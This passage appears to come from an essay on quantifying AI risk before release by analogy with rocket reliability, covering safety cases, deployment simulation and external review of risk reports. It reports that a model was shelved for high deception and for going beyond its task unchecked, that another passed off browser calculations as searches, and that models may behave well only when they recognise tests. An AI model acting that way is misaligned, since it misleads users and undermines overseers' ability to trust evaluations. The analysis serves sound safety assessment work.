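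Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply the same idea to full-size models without access to their internal workings. They start with random prompts, keep the ones that produce the most extreme responses, generate variations on those, and repeat until some responses cross the chosen threshold. If each of three rounds keeps the top 10% of prompts, and 20% of the final prompts cross the threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. Direct sampling would need about 15,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such response.

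They applied the method to ten models with downloadable weights and two leading commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and sometimes needed as few as 200 evaluations. The behaviours they studied were overlong responses and endless repetition, which waste computing power but are far from catastrophic.

The estimates varied widely with the source of the random prompts. Eshra and colleagues build prompts from the vocabulary of a second language model, and changing that model changes which prompts are common. They warn that the results are reference measures, not estimates of how often a behaviour happens in use. This is the same reference class problem that arises with rockets, since the estimate depends on which prompts are chosen. A fixed set of prompts can still show which of two models fails more often on it, much as a PRA can rank designs even when its total is unreliable.

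### Forecasts that developers can check

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have a new model write the next response. They count how often the new model misbehaves and use this to predict the rate after release. They point out that most other evaluations are unrepresentative of real use and that models can generally recognise them as tests. Using real conversations reduces both problems.

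The prediction can also be proved wrong, which is unusual for an estimate made before deployment. *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), an outside summary, reports that the study covered about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurred 10 times in 100,000 responses might have been forecast at 15 or about 7. The worst errors were around tenfold. OpenAI's online account of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for GPT-5.4, the method correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 92% of the categories where it changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

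One new kind of misbehaviour appeared in that period, in which GPT-5.1 used a web browser as a calculator and presented this to users as a search. According to the same outside summary, automated auditing would have caught it before release.

This is good evidence that developers can forecast common misbehaviour in familiar conversations, but weaker evidence about rare or new dangers. Even 1.3 million conversations without a failure would show, at 95% confidence, only that the rate was below about 1 in 430,000. Old conversations also come from people using a weaker model, and users may give a more capable one different work. OpenAI acknowledges that privacy generally prevents outsiders from seeing the real conversations that make the evidence valuable.

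### How much confidence a safety case can carry

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves. They examined part of a safety case arguing that a model would not add unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. This part claims that if someone used the model for a new type of attack, the company would notice and take the model offline within seven days. That allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down.

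The argument has seven components, counting the evidence for these three claims and the assumptions that connect them. As an illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave the three pieces of evidence probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. Multiplying these by the probabilities of the assumptions gave 20% confidence in the overall claim. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each component, gave zero.

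For overall confidence to reach 95%, each of the seven components would need about 99.3%, since 0.993⁷ is roughly 0.95. Barrett and colleagues think this would be very hard to achieve. A full safety case has many more components, and with 50, each would need 99.9%.

These calculations probably make good arguments look too weak. Every added claim lowers the estimated chance of success, so a thorough case scores worse than one that leaves its assumptions unstated. The components also depend on each other, since the same team and budget may support both detection and shutdown. A second argument for the same conclusion can raise confidence if it relies on different evidence. Barrett and colleagues recommend using the numbers with caution and asking outsiders to find faults in the argument.

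They also describe a problem that more careful arithmetic would not solve. A developer who cannot predict new kinds of attack may promise to monitor for them after release, but the monitoring might miss them. Estimating that risk requires knowing something about attacks that nobody could predict.

OpenAI has started to build safety cases into its own decisions. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should not continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, without structured safety documents. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes different safeguards for research, use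 by staff and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. NASA's launcher categories similarly limit what is at stake until there is more evidence.

### A model that failed its tests

On 28 September 2026, the day it published its proposals on safety cases, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had found high levels of deception in the model and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authority and one on reporting what it had done.

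The decision shows that test results can stop a commercially valuable release. The comparison with the previous model was enough to justify it without an estimate of the probability of disaster. Failing such a test is stronger evidence than passing it, because a model has little to gain from appearing more deceptive than it is.

When an AI developer tests one version of a model after another, a pass becomes weaker evidence of safety unless the developer has fixed the cause of the earlier failure. Suppose each unsafe version has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer tests up to five unsafe versions and releases the first to pass, the chance of releasing an unsafe model is 67%. Testers can guard against this by hiding some tests from the developer until the final version is ready.

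### Reviewing a claim of low risk

Anthropic publishes overall judgements of the risk that its models will act against their developers' intentions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, the company had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. These ratings are in words, so readers cannot compare them directly with NASA's 1 in 270.

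Two of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports have had outside review. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read an unredacted draft of the pilot report for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026 it reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted version (METR, 2026).

In October 2026 METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

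The reason for a low risk rating matters as much as the rating itself. A small rocket may be safe for a distant town because it cannot carry enough fuel to get there, but that does not show that the next, larger rocket will be safe. If an AI system's risk is low because its capabilities are limited, the rating stops being valid when capabilities grow and could not be applied to a transformative system.

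A developer's report of low risk is weak evidence if the same process would probably have produced it even if the risk were high. Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic's process would lead to a rating of "low" 90% of the time if the risk were low and 70% of the time if it were high. Someone who initially thought high and low risk equally likely should then put the chance of low risk at only 56% after reading the report.

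Better access could make such reviews more informative. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce will examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on site. Examining them on site is closer to how government engineers inspect a new launcher than reading a finished report is.

### Ten thousand clean tests

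The methods for rockets can also be applied directly to an AI system. The inputs in the following example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real system.

A developer runs 10,000 tests of a new system and sees no serious failure. Because the tests only partly resemble a real deployment, an analyst counts each one as a hundredth of a deployment. Together they count as 100 deployments without a serious failure, and the success-run formula then gives 97% reliability at 95% confidence.

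That is a confidence bound, and a decision needs a probability of failure. With a uniform prior, 100 clean deployments give the next one a 1 in 102 chance of failing, or about 1%. The analyst also thinks there is a 5% chance that the tests are uninformative, for example because the system behaves well only when it recognises a test. In that case, failure is as likely as success. The formula for a flawed argument combines the two possibilities:

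0.95 × 1/102 + 0.05 × 1/2 = 3.4%

More clean tests can shrink only the first term, so they cannot bring the total risk below the second term, which is 2.5%.

The table changes one input at a time.

| Inputs | Reliability shown at 95% confidence | Total risk | Lowest possible risk with unlimited tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 97% | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| 100,000 tests | 99.7% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
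| 1,000,000 tests | 99.97% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Each test counts as 1/1,000 of a deployment | 74% | 10.4% | 2.5% |
| Each test counts as 1/10,000 | 5% | 34% | 2.5% |
| 1% chance that the tests are uninformative | 97% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 20% chance that the tests are uninformative | 97% | 10.8% | 10% |
| 10% risk of failure if the tests are uninformative | 97% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 90% risk of failure if the tests are uninformative | 97% | 5.4% | 4.5% |

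Running ten times as many tests lowers the estimated risk by less than a percentage point, while cutting the doubt about the tests from 5% to 1% reduces the risk by more than half. But if each test provides only 1/10,000 as much evidence as a deployment, the tests barely change the estimate, and most of the estimated risk comes from the uniform prior.

Giving every test the same weight is optimistic. If the 10,000 tests are variations on 200 scenarios, and the scenario alone determines the result, they provide only as much evidence as two deployments, and the total risk is 26%.

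The 5% must also be the analyst's doubt about the tests after seeing the results. Clean results can increase that doubt, because a test that can never reveal a failure always comes back clean. Suppose the analyst began with a 5% doubt and thought that informative tests had a 50% chance of all coming back clean. After 10,000 clean tests, the doubt should rise to 9.5%, and the lowest possible risk to 4.8%. A few failures of an expected kind would offer some reassurance by showing that the tests can detect something.

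A second source of evidence can lower the limit. If containment tests would independently justify the same conclusion, also with 5% doubt, the limit drops to about 0.13%. If the containment tests are uninformative in half the cases where the behaviour tests are uninformative, the limit is 1.25%. The higher figure seems more realistic, because a system able to recognise one kind of test may well recognise the other.

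To claim that the total risk meets a stricter target of 1 in 1,000, the analyst would need to put the chance that the tests are uninformative below 1 in 500, even with unlimited testing. If the case for the tests had seven components, like the one Barrett and colleagues examined, each would need to be 99.97% certain.

Developers could base this doubt on how often serious problems have appeared in releases after clean tests. With a uniform prior, 18 releases without such a problem would justify a 5% doubt about the next. If one of the 18 had such a problem, the doubt would rise to 10%, and the lowest possible risk would double to 5%. Anthropic has had at least one such release, Mythos 5.
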